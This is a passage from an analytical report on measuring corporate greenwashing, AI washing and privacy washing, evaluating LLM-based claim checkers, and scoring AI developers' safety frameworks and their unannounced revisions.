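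Publishing bad news lowers the score on this measure but raises a score based on Bloomberg's data, so a polluter that publishes everything would look good on this measure and bad on the other. This may be why Yu and colleagues found the highest Bloomberg-based scores in heavily polluting sectors, while *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* found less selective disclosure among more damaging companies, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny.

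### ESG ratings as a measure of performance

Few industries have anything like the utilities' fuel records, so many researchers measure performance with ESG ratings. But the rating agencies often disagree. MIT's Sloan business school reported an average correlation of 0.61 between the ratings of five agencies.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, studied six agencies and divided the disagreement into three sources:

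- Measurement accounts for 56%. Agencies assess the same subject with different indicators. One might judge Halden's climate record by its emissions and another by whether it has a climate policy.
- Scope accounts for 38%. One agency might include Halden's political lobbying while another ignores it.
- Weights account for 6%. Agencies differ in how much each subject counts towards the total.

Yu and colleagues adjusted the weights of the Asset4 ratings to match Bloomberg's. This made the two scores more comparable, but differences in weights are the smallest source of disagreement. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences its marks in specific categories. For example, a company known for treating its staff well might get a better environmental mark than it deserves.

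Subtraction makes the disagreement worse. Suppose two research teams use the same disclosure scores but get their ratings from different agencies. If each set of ratings has a correlation of 0.69 with disclosure, and the two sets have a correlation of 0.61 with each other, the correlation between the teams' gap scores is:

(1 − 2 × 0.69 + 0.61) / (2 − 2 × 0.69) = 0.23 / 0.62 ≈ 0.37

The teams would often disagree about which companies were the worst greenwashers, because subtracting the agencies' ratings from disclosure scores removes much of what the agencies agree on but keeps most of their disagreement.

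Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the ratings, though noisy, contain a signal, especially about the relation between ESG scores and stock returns. They oppose making agencies use a standard method because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. Averaging several agencies' ratings would reduce the noise in a gap score, but it wouldn't remove errors that the agencies share.

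One likely shared error is rewarding companies for what they write. Agencies get much of their information from companies, and the studies of style suggested that the way a company writes may affect its rating. Suppose Halden publishes a much longer report and moves from the 60th to the 90th percentile for talk, but changes nothing at its kilns. If its performance rating stays at the 40th percentile, its gap rises from 20 to 50. But if the report impresses the agency enough to move Halden's performance rating up to the 60th percentile, the gap rises only to 30. A company that fully convinced the agency might show no gap.

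The correlation of 0.69 between disclosure and performance could partly reflect this problem. It could also arise because companies with good records want to publish more, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the correlation alone. Company size is another possible cause. The Kleinman Center's *Mitigating Climate Change Through Green Investments* argues that size strongly predicts a high environmental score, whether or not the company has low emissions. Large companies also have more staff to answer an agency's questions.

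Companies respond to the ratings as well. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings* (2024) found that the companies that lost the most when Refinitiv changed its scoring method in 2020 improved their scores more in later years, across the environmental, social and governance categories. Companies that had gained from the change showed no similar improvement. The companies that lost may have changed their conduct or worked out which information the new method rewarded.

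### Diversity washing

Workforce records are less open to this problem than a rating agency's opinion. *Diversity Washing* (2024), by Baker, Larcker and colleagues, compares how much US public companies said about diversity, equity and inclusion with the gender and racial diversity of their employees. It calls companies "diversity washers" if they said more than would be expected from their workforce, an approach close to the residual method.

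Diversity washers were more likely to be penalised for discrimination, so the measure seems to capture more than enthusiastic writing. Yet they also received better ESG ratings and attracted more money from ESG-focused investors. If Baker and colleagues had used ESG ratings to measure performance, many of these companies would have looked better than they were.

A company with few women engineers may talk about diversity because it has started trying to recruit more. Its workforce would take years to change, so a researcher would learn more by comparing its statements with its later hiring.

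### AI washing

AI washing means overstating how much a company uses artificial intelligence or how capable its AI is, whereas safety-washing means overstating how safe an AI developer or its work is. A furniture maker that describes an ordinary spreadsheet as "AI-driven forecasting" is AI washing. A developer with extremely capable models has little need to overstate their abilities, but it could still exaggerate how carefully it tests them. Patents, job advertisements and spending on computers can help show whether a company has AI, but not whether that AI is safe.

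Two studies from April 2026 measure AI washing among companies listed on mainland China's stock exchanges. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, covered about 2,300 companies from 2018 to mid-2025, excluding financial and information technology companies. They counted AI terms in reports and presentations, then increased the score if a model that reads both images and text judged that the charts and slides didn't support the claims. Their performance index combined three measures:

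- the share of a company's new patents that were invention patents, which get a stricter examination than other types;
- spending on software, data and similar assets, relative to revenue;
- the share of pay that went to technical research staff.

The patent and pay measures aren't limited to AI, so a carmaker that patents batteries and hires chemists would score well on both even if its claims about AI were empty.

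As with the climate studies, the result depends on the comparison. Among companies in the same industry, one standard deviation more AI talk went with 0.052 standard deviations more investment in the next quarter, a small but statistically significant relation. When Wen and Guo compared each company with itself over time, the coefficient fell to 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. They take this as evidence of a systematic gap between talk and action. But companies that talk more about AI than others in their industry also invest slightly more, and the comparison over time shows only that a company's investment doesn't rise in the year after it starts talking more. A year may be too short to see a rise, since a patent office can take longer than that to grant an invention patent.

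Wen and Guo also classed a company as AI washing if its talk was in the top 30% of its industry and its investment over the next four quarters was in the bottom half. This applied to 12.4% of their observations. If talk and investment were unrelated, we would expect 15% (0.30 × 0.50). The 12.4% therefore mostly reflects where they set the thresholds and is not evidence that AI washing is widespread.

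Wen and Guo found that AI talk was associated with higher share prices in the days around earnings announcements. At the companies they classed as AI washing, however, one standard deviation more talk was associated with returns about 7 percentage points lower over the following 180 days. They interpret this as investors discovering the truth. But their classification depends on investment during the next four quarters, which overlap with those 180 days. A company whose sales collapsed during that time would probably cut its investment and lose market value, whether or not it had exaggerated its AI.

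In a different and more persuasive test, companies classed as AI washing had also written unusually often about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, with no sign that they later built businesses around either technology. This suggests that some companies habitually associate themselves with whatever technology is fashionable.

In the other study, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo (2026) trained a program to detect AI washing, using 88,412 quarterly observations of 4,892 companies from 2019 to mid-2025. The program extracts claims about AI from a company's reports and checks them against the company's images and videos and against outside evidence, including AI patents, advertisements for AI jobs, research spending and purchases of computing equipment.

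The full program had an F1 of 0.882 on observations from 2024 and 2025. It scored 0.818 without the outside evidence, and a program that used only text scored 0.657. But Wen and Guo had chosen candidates for labelling by selecting companies with a lot of AI talk and little AI investment, so adding investment data may have helped the program reconstruct their selection rule as well as recognise false claims.

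The selection figures are also hard to believe. A candidate had to be in the top quarter of its industry for talk and the bottom quarter for investment. Only about 22,100 observations can be in the top quarter for talk, yet Wen and Guo report 21,847 candidates. That would mean about 99% of the companies that talked most were also in the bottom quarter for investment, which contradicts the positive relation in their other study. Either they applied a different rule or one of the numbers is wrong.

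The best evidence for the program comes from China's securities regulator. Wen and Guo withheld 1,247 observations in which the regulator had confirmed that a company broke disclosure rules about AI, and the program identified 89% of them. These cases are much closer to proven deception than a large gap score is. They aren't fully independent of the labels, since two of the six experts who labelled the training data had been enforcement officers at the regulator. It is also unclear how often the program would flag an honest company. Wen and Guo report a precision of 0.812 for this test, but the precision would have been 1 if every case was a confirmed violation. They must have included other companies in the calculation, and the false alarm rate depends on which ones they chose.

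## Checking individual claims with language models

A gap score might show that Halden Cement exaggerates more than its competitors, but it doesn't identify which sentences are misleading. Claim checking evaluates individual claims rather than a company's average language. It gives a verdict on each claim, ideally with the evidence for it.

Suppose Halden says in an advertisement, "We cut our carbon emissions by 4% last year." A specificity classifier should label this claim specific, because it gives an amount and a date. But 4% was the fall in Halden's emissions per tonne of cement, and its total emissions rose from 4.0 to 4.4 million tonnes. To detect this, a program has to find both figures and distinguish emissions per tonne from total emissions.

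### From a claim to a verdict

Most claim-checking systems combine a search program with a language model, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *EmeraldMind*, describe a system of this kind for detecting greenwashing. It would check Halden's claim in four steps:

1. **Extract the claim.** A language model identifies the company (Halden), the indicator (carbon emissions), the change (a 4% cut) and the year.
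2. **Retrieve evidence.** The program searches two stores of information built from companies' ESG reports. One contains short passages, and the program takes the eight closest in meaning to the claim. The other is a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts such as "Halden, reports, emissions of 4.4 million tonnes".
3. **Judge support.** A language model compares the claim with the evidence, labels it "greenwashing" or "not greenwashing", and writes a justification.
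4. **Abstain if necessary.** If the evidence is insufficient, the model gives no verdict.

The model's verdict can depend on which passages the search returns. If the search returns only a passage about emissions per tonne, the model may accept Halden's claim. If it also returns the table of total emissions, the model can reject the claim. If it returns neither, the model should abstain.

EmeraldMind's evidence comes from the companies. If Halden had also misreported its total emissions, its claim would match the evidence. A journalist would look for an outside source, such as the emissions a plant reports to its regulator. Kaoukis and colleagues suggest adding regulatory data in future, but Florstedt and colleagues found it difficult to automate checks against external sources.

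### ChatReport and unsupported answers

A language model can misread even the right document. In *CHATREPORT*, Ni, Bingler and colleagues (2023) tested for this in an early system that answered questions about sustainability reports. ChatReport split each report into 500-character chunks and usually retrieved the 20 most relevant to a question. ChatGPT then wrote an answer and listed the chunks it had used. The questions followed the TCFD's 11 recommendations, and Ni and colleagues analysed 1,015 reports this way.

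Annotators checked 110 answers about ten reports, and counted an answer as hallucinated if the report didn't fully support it. The reports fully supported 83.63% of ChatGPT's answers, but only 69.09% of those from GPT-4, then the more advanced model, because GPT-4 summarised more loosely and drew unnecessary inferences. Only 75% of ChatGPT's supported answers also listed their sources correctly, so about 63% of all its answers were both supported and correctly sourced.

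Some errors came from the way ChatReport split the text into chunks. One chunk broke off after "additional costs associated with tracking", and another began with "climate hazards". The model joined them and reported a cost of tracking climate hazards that appeared in neither chunk. Current models can read a whole report at once, which avoids this error.

ChatReport's main limitation, which better models don't remove, is that it compares its answers with the report but doesn't check the report against outside evidence. It also scores each report from 0 to 100 on how closely it follows the TCFD's guidelines. Ni and colleagues point out that this score measures disclosure, not what a company has done about climate change. Halden could score well by describing in detail a plan it never carried out.

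### How accurate is EmeraldMind?

Kaoukis and colleagues tested EmeraldMind on two sets of claims. GreenClaims contains 91 real cases from news reports and regulatory records, but they could use only the 51 for which they had a matching ESG report. To get more claims, they created EmeraldData by having a language model write 620, some truthful and some false, from information about news articles. The same model then labelled them.

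These results are for the version of EmeraldMind that combines both evidence stores, compared with a language model without retrieved evidence. Both systems had a few worked examples in their instructions.

| Test set | System | Claims answered | Correct | Accuracy on answered claims | Correct as a share of all claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GreenClaims (51) | Model alone | 16 | 16 | 100% | 31% |
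| GreenClaims (51) | EmeraldMind | 39 | 36 | 92% | 71% |
| EmeraldData (620) | Model alone | 121 | 114 | 94% | 18% |
| EmeraldData (620) | EmeraldMind | 463 | 388 | 84% | 63% |

The model alone has higher accuracy because it abstains on most claims. On GreenClaims, adding evidence produced 20 more correct verdicts and three more wrong ones. On EmeraldData, it produced 274 more correct verdicts and 68 more wrong ones. That trade-off might suit a journalist looking for leads, but probably not a regulator planning to publish the verdicts.

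In EmeraldData, 395 of the 620 claims are not greenwashing, so a program that always answered "not greenwashing" would be right 64% of the time, slightly more often than EmeraldMind. This comparison is harsh on EmeraldMind because it counts every abstention as a failure, but it shows that the last column means little unless the reader knows the mix of claims. Kaoukis and colleagues don't report false accusations separately from missed cases, although a false accusation could do far more harm than a missed case.

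A language model invented the false claims in EmeraldData to contradict the news. They are probably easier to judge than Halden's claim, which is based on a true figure. GreenClaims is more realistic but small. With only 39 answered claims, an accuracy of 92% is compatible with a true rate of about 79% to 98%.

A convincing justification is weak evidence that the verdict is right. Kaoukis and colleagues used another language model to rank the justifications. On GreenClaims, it ranked those based on retrieved passages first for 39 of the 51 claims and those based on the knowledge graph first for the other 12. Yet the graph version got 35 verdicts right and the passage version only 27. Calamai and colleagues warn that superficial cues can influence both human and machine evaluators. In one study they discuss, only one of the two chatbots gave page references, so evaluators could have picked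 the "more accurate" answer without checking its content.

### Contradictions within one document

A program can look for contradictions within a company's own documents without searching for outside evidence. Halden might write on page 3 of its report that all its electricity is renewable, and on page 70 list a contract with a coal-fired power station. The program couldn't determine which statement was true, but the conflict would be worth investigating. If Halden left out the contract, the program would have no conflict to detect.

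*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) applies this method to privacy policies. It covers 123 companies' policies collected in January 2026 and 115 collected in 2015. Three language models split each policy into short statements and labelled them as commitments or practices. Brackin kept the statements that at least two models extracted, and paired each commitment with practices from the same policy.

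This produced 95,585 pairs of statements for the 2026 policies. Brackin used filters to discard most of them, such as pairs whose statements were about different actors or were too dissimilar in meaning. A program then estimated whether the remaining pairs conflicted. Finally, a more expensive panel of three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged 293 pairs by majority vote.

The panel found 32 contradictions in the 2026 policies, at 15 of the 123 companies (12.2%), and 79 in the 2015 policies, at 42 of the 115 companies (36.5%). Part of the difference comes from the filters, which were stricter for the 2026 policies. When Brackin repeated the analysis in August 2026 with the same filters for both groups, the rate was still about twice as high in 2015. Companies may have begun to word their policies more carefully under newer privacy laws, or the two samples may contain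 different kinds of companies.

Some of the contradictions are debatable. Walmart promised in its policy not to give customers' text-messaging consent data to third parties for the third parties' own marketing, but also stated that it disclosed all categories of personal information to certain third parties. All three models classified this as a contradiction, but the second statement doesn't mention marketing, so both could be true. The hospital group Kaleida Health had the most contradictions in 2015, with nine. It promised to obtain written authorisation before sharing health information, then listed exceptions, as US health privacy law requires.

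Brackin states that no human experts have validated the verdicts, so the share of reported contradictions that are real is unknown. Brackin read all 111 and found none that seemed clearly wrong, but already knew the panel's verdicts. Brackin also has a commercial interest as the founder of a company that develops privacy-policy analysis technology.

An earlier pilot gives more reason for caution. A human reviewer examined 71 pairs that the cheaper program had flagged and considered 45 of them genuine contradictions. The panel rejected 57 of the 71, so it rejected at least 31 that the reviewer considered genuine. The cheaper program also missed 112 of the 126 pairs that the panel confirmed in the pilot, because it scored them too low to flag.

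The rate for 2026 also depends heavily on how Brackin counts. It falls to 6.5% of companies if all three models must agree. In the August analysis, it rose to 20.3% when the panel judged every pair that the cheaper program had flagged, including those with less similar wording.

The makers of the three judge models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were among the 123 companies. The panel judged one pair each from Anthropic and OpenAI and unanimously rejected both. It confirmed all four of Google's pairs, although Google's model dissented on two. That model dissented on about half of all confirmed contradictions, so its dissents on Google's pairs aren't evidence of favouritism, but six pairs are far too few to rule it out.

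In August, Brackin replaced the judges with models from three Chinese developers whose policies were not in the study. Under the original selection rule, 13.0% of companies had a contradiction, close to the first result. Google's four contradictions did not reappear, but this is weak evidence about bias because the filters now removed contradictions like three of them. The similar overall rate makes it less likely that the result depended on the choice of judges, but both panels could make the same mistakes.

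A company can pass this kind of test by promising less. The models extracted only three commitments from Airbnb's policy, which left little to contradict. Hedging also helps a company pass, because the judges' instructions allow any practice that the wording of a commitment leaves open, such as sharing data with advertisers when the policy says "We may share data with partners."

### What accuracy means without verified cases

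Calamai and colleagues found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases, which makes claim checking harder to evaluate. GreenClaims comes closest, but its 91 claims are too few to train a program or measure its accuracy precisely. Most researchers therefore still test their programs on stand-ins for greenwashing, such as vagueness.

A reported accuracy figure then applies only to the stand-in task. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are misleading, and that 50 of those and 300 of the 900 honest claims are vague. A program that identified vague claims perfectly would score 100% on its own test. Used to detect greenwashing, it would flag 350 claims, of which only 50 (14%) were misleading, and miss the other 50 misleading claims. To convert accuracy on vagueness into accuracy on greenwashing, a researcher would need to know how often misleading and honest claims are vague, which requires verified cases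 that nobody has.

A classifier's test score also depends on how common the target category is in the test set. Researchers often test on balanced sets, in which half the texts belong to that category. Calamai and colleagues calculate that a classifier with an F1 of 90% on such a set would drop to 47% if only 5% of texts belonged to the category. For example, if a classifier flags 90% of the relevant texts and 10% of the others, then in a set of 1,000 texts it would flag 45 of the 50 relevant ones and 95 of the 950 irrelevant ones, so about two-thirds of its alerts would be false.

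Real collections can be even more lopsided. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes a study by the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) of more than seven million online advertisements, of which only around 1% made environmental claims. At that rate, the same classifier would have an F1 of about 15%, and 11 out of 12 alerts would be false. The classifier only finds environmental claims, and identifying the misleading ones is a further task.

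Human labels help only if the labellers can tell what is true. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) used several open language models to label climate advertisements on social media according to whether they fitted a definition of greenwashing as false or misleading statements. To evaluate the models, three research assistants labelled 1,000 of the advertisements, a check that Brackin's panel lacks. But even perfect agreement would show only that the models interpreted the advertisements as the assistants did, because nobody can tell from the words "we cut our carbon emissions by 4%" whether emissions fell.

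### Labels from courts, regulators and journalists

Calamai and colleagues propose taking labels from third parties, such as regulators, courts and investigative journalists. A regulator can demand documents and hear the company's defence, which an annotator with a paragraph of text cannot do. Calamai and colleagues also warn that an unvalidated prediction of greenwashing could be defamatory. Relying on published rulings would reduce that risk, since researchers would not be making the accusation themselves.

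Such labels would over-represent the cases that somebody noticed and pursued. The ASA's study, for example, covered advertisements in Google searches and on websites, so it could not have found a false emissions figure in a cement maker's report. Regulators and reporters may also prefer well-known companies and claims that are easy to disprove.

Suppose 100 consumer brands and 100 industrial suppliers each make one misleading claim, and regulators act against 20 of the brands and one supplier. A program trained on these rulings could learn to recognise the language of consumer advertising instead of deception. If researchers also label every other claim "honest", 179 misleading claims will be mislabelled. Tests using those labels would then count it as an error whenever the program correctly flagged one of these claims.

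Researchers can reduce the second problem by taking their examples of honest claims only from those that an authority investigated and cleared. The first is harder to solve, because no archive of rulings contains the cases that went unnoticed. Researchers could pay experts to investigate a random sample of claims, but this would be slow, and the experts would lack a regulator's power to demand documents. Testing models on rulings would still be clearly better than testing them on stand-in tasks, as long as researchers describe the result as accuracy on cases that authorities pursued.

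Accusations of greenwashing are easier to collect than rulings, but they are weaker evidence. Eckberg, Dorfleitner and colleagues (2026) published a dataset of such accusations against companies from 2011 to 2023 to accompany *Determinants and forecasting of corporate greenwashing behavior*. A program trained on it would learn which companies people accuse, and some of those accusations may be wrong.

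### Sensitivity to wording

A claim checker should give the same verdict when only the wording changes. *Towards Automatic Green Claim Detection* (Woloszyn, Kobti and Schmitt, 2021) tested this on classifiers of green claims in tweets. The classifiers performed well on ordinary text, but swapping words or characters could mislead them, even with a change as small as "sustianable" for "sustainable". Woloszyn and colleagues note that such alterations are common on social networks. Calamai and colleagues conclude that the classifiers relied heavily on particular words.

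The same weakness can appear without a deliberate attack. Calamai and colleagues gave ClimateBERT's climate classifier two nearly identical sentences about a company that had made 10 million products in a year. It labelled the sentence about solar panels "climate" and the one about computers "non-climate". But if the company's ordinary business is making solar panels, the first sentence only reports production, just as the second does.

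A change of topic can cause larger errors. Braun and colleagues tested models on sustainability topics withheld from training. With ordinary fine-tuning, T5's F1 fell by 8 points in one test and 34 in another, depending on which topics they withheld. A company could therefore make a classifier much less reliable just by shifting its reporting to a new topic.

These experiments used small models, and current ones are much less likely to misjudge a claim because of a misspelling. A harder test would pair changes that should affect the verdict with changes that shouldn't. For example, adding "per tonne of cement" to Halden's claim should change the verdict because it makes the claim true, while misspelling "emissions" should make no difference.

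## Scoring the texts that AI developers publish

AI developers publish several kinds of text that researchers can score. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will test its models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. A system card accompanies the release of a model and describes the tests the company ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Companies also announce products, research and policies in posts on their websites.

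Safety frameworks are the closest counterpart to a climate plan, because they consist largely of commitments. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model crosses a "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The trigger and the action are fairly specific, but OpenAI decides when the risks are low enough.

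At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. These counts record only whether a framework covers a subject, so a company that "may consider" a pause counts the same as one that promises to pause.

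### Laws that refer to safety frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, turned these voluntary documents into legal obligations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

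The law doesn't set a standard for what a framework must promise. Developers only have to describe whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company that writes "we may pause" instead of "we will pause" can decide not to pause without breaking a promise.

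Companies can also change their promises. They must review their frameworks at least once a year, and if they make a "material modification" they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define this term.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act or show this in another way. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code requires more of a framework's content than California does. For instance, signatories must define measurable levels of risk.

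### Counting "safety" and "ethics" on OpenAI's website

The simplest talk score for an AI developer is again a word count. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and recorded how often each appeared in each year. These are some of their counts:

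| Concept | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced the appointment of a chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text.

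The words don't always mean what a reader might expect. Use of "policy" peaked in 2017 because OpenAI was writing about reinforcement learning, a training method in which a "policy" is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. Some mentions of "safety" in 2019 refer to Safety Gym, a software platform OpenAI released that year. Wilfley and colleagues found these uses, which can't be identified from word counts alone, by reading the surrounding phrases.

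The counts are also not adjusted for how much OpenAI published. "Safe" may have risen from 384 to 687 partly because there were more articles, or longer ones. Comparing the words with each other avoids this problem. For every 100 uses of "safe", there were about 16 uses of "risk" in 2019 and 56 in 2024, so "risk" did become more common relative to "safe". Uses of "ethics" fell from about two per 100 uses of "safe" to about one. Wilfley and colleagues write that OpenAI increasingly omits the vocabulary of ethics, but in their counts the website had hardly ever used it.

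Wilfley and colleagues also conclude that OpenAI engaged in significant "ethics-washing", which means using ethics to improve its reputation without letting it constrain decisions. The word counts can't support this, because they include nothing about OpenAI's decisions. If OpenAI had doubled or halved its spending on safety tests in 2024, its website could still have contained 687 mentions of safety. Word choice is also a poor guide to which problems a company works on, since a company might describe biased medical advice as a problem of safety, fairness or reliability and never mention ethics. Wilfley and colleagues leave the comparison with OpenAI's practices to future research.

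### Scoring frameworks against a list of criteria

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, read the commitments in the twelve frameworks and scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and reducing risks, as well as governance, meaning who makes the decisions and who checks them.

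Each framework gets between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0%, a bare acknowledgement gets 10%, and partial coverage with few details gets 25%. The higher scores are 50%, 75%, 90% and, for an exemplary commitment, 100%. Stelling and colleagues take a weighted average of the criteria within each of the four areas and give the areas equal weight in the overall score. Anthropic's framework, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four areas, and 34% overall.

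| Developer | Overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was low, at 18%, but the benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and even a framework that combined the best answer to each criterion from any of the twelve would score only 54%. The scores are more useful for comparing frameworks than for judging whether any is good enough. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

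Discretionary wording lowers a score, so "we may consider" gets less credit than "we will". Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most frameworks at the points that matter most, including decisions to pause development. Several companies also tie their standards to their competitors' standards. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might not cross it if a rival had already released something similar. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, but promised to publicly acknowledge the overall risk if it did.

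xAI and Google DeepMind lost points for replacing firm wording with discretionary wording. xAI committed in its February 2025 draft to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the August 2025 version it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had written that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to deploy, "will be updated" through further testing, but changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

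Stelling and colleagues warn that they assess written commitments, not practice. A company with careful engineers would still score badly if its framework were short, and an excellent framework would score well even if the company ignored it. As an example of a company not following its commitments, they cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share test results.

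The scores also reflect whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. Amazon got the highest mark for protecting its models from theft, 74%, after devoting nearly three pages to details such as its encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI got 40%, but this doesn't mean that Amazon's models are harder to steal. A company can also earn marks for defining a threshold for dangerous capabilities, even if it sets the threshold so high that a model would cause harm before reaching it. Scorecards that give more weight to conduct rank some companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for example, put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework is more explicit.

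Two of the researchers produced the first scores, two others reviewed them for consistency, and the team then revised them until few disagreements remained. That process probably removed careless mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a second team would independently reach the same scores, which Krippendorff's alpha would measure. Stelling and colleagues partly make up for this by publishing the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can see why it got 10% and dispute the score.

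The ranking is also out of date. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have also published new versions since the assessment, so half of the scores are for old versions.

### Do companies announce what they change?

Most people will rely on a company's own summary of the changes to its framework rather than compare two versions line by line. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much that summary leaves out. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and each company's account of each revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Seven companies had published more than one version. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

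A change is material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording and renumbering don't count. Zhu then asks what someone who read only the company's account would learn about each material change:

- A change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments that includes it, had changed in this direction.
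- It is partly announced if the account mentions the subject but not what happened to it. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", which doesn't tell the reader that the discussions became less frequent.
- It is silent if the account doesn't identify it at all.

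The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

If a company makes 10 material changes, it might announce 3, partly announce 3 and not announce the other 4. Its strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 7/10, or 70%. Its lenient rate, which counts only the 4 it did not announce at all, is 4/10, or 40%.

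Companies published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 252 (64%) counted as silent under the strict definition and 118 (30%) under the lenient one.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
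| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI published no account of its four revisions, so it has no rate, and the least communicative company in the study doesn't affect the headline figures. If we counted its 88 material changes as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The figures also leave out the most transparent revisions. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its revisions, and these would have a rate of zero. Zhu traced one of them, found five material changes, and confirmed that the redline marked all five.

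Longer accounts were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words, but it leaves out 58 of the 86 material changes under the strict definition. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, although eight revisions are too few to be confident about this.

The rate also depends on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a company announces that it has "simplified" a section containing five commitments, counting by commitment may turn up several silent changes, while counting by section turns up none. Counting by section lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

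Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file without changing its version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta made one that narrowed the scope of its whole framework. The original had covered models that "match or exceed" the most capable ones available, and Meta deleted "match or".

### Are companies weakening their frameworks?

Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings and removals are just under half of all material changes, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that the frameworks shrank by three-quarters. A count of changes also can't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because deleting one promise to pause may matter more than adding ten promises to hold meetings.

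Companies were also less open about weakening. On the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu connects this with theories of organisations that display good intentions to outsiders while doing something else, but does not infer a motive. The people who write changelogs may simply be more enthusiastic about the parts they added.

This difference almost disappears under the lenient definition, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Companies were therefore about as likely to omit a weakening entirely as a strengthening, but more likely to mention a weakening without making clear what had changed. The comparison rests on only 54 strengthenings, with two in OpenAI's revision and four in each of three others.

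The laws have made no visible difference so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. The samples are too small to show that the law failed, but Zhu gives a plausible reason it might. California requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks. The EU's Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed, which a general summary could satisfy. Neither requires a list of what changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change with its direction.

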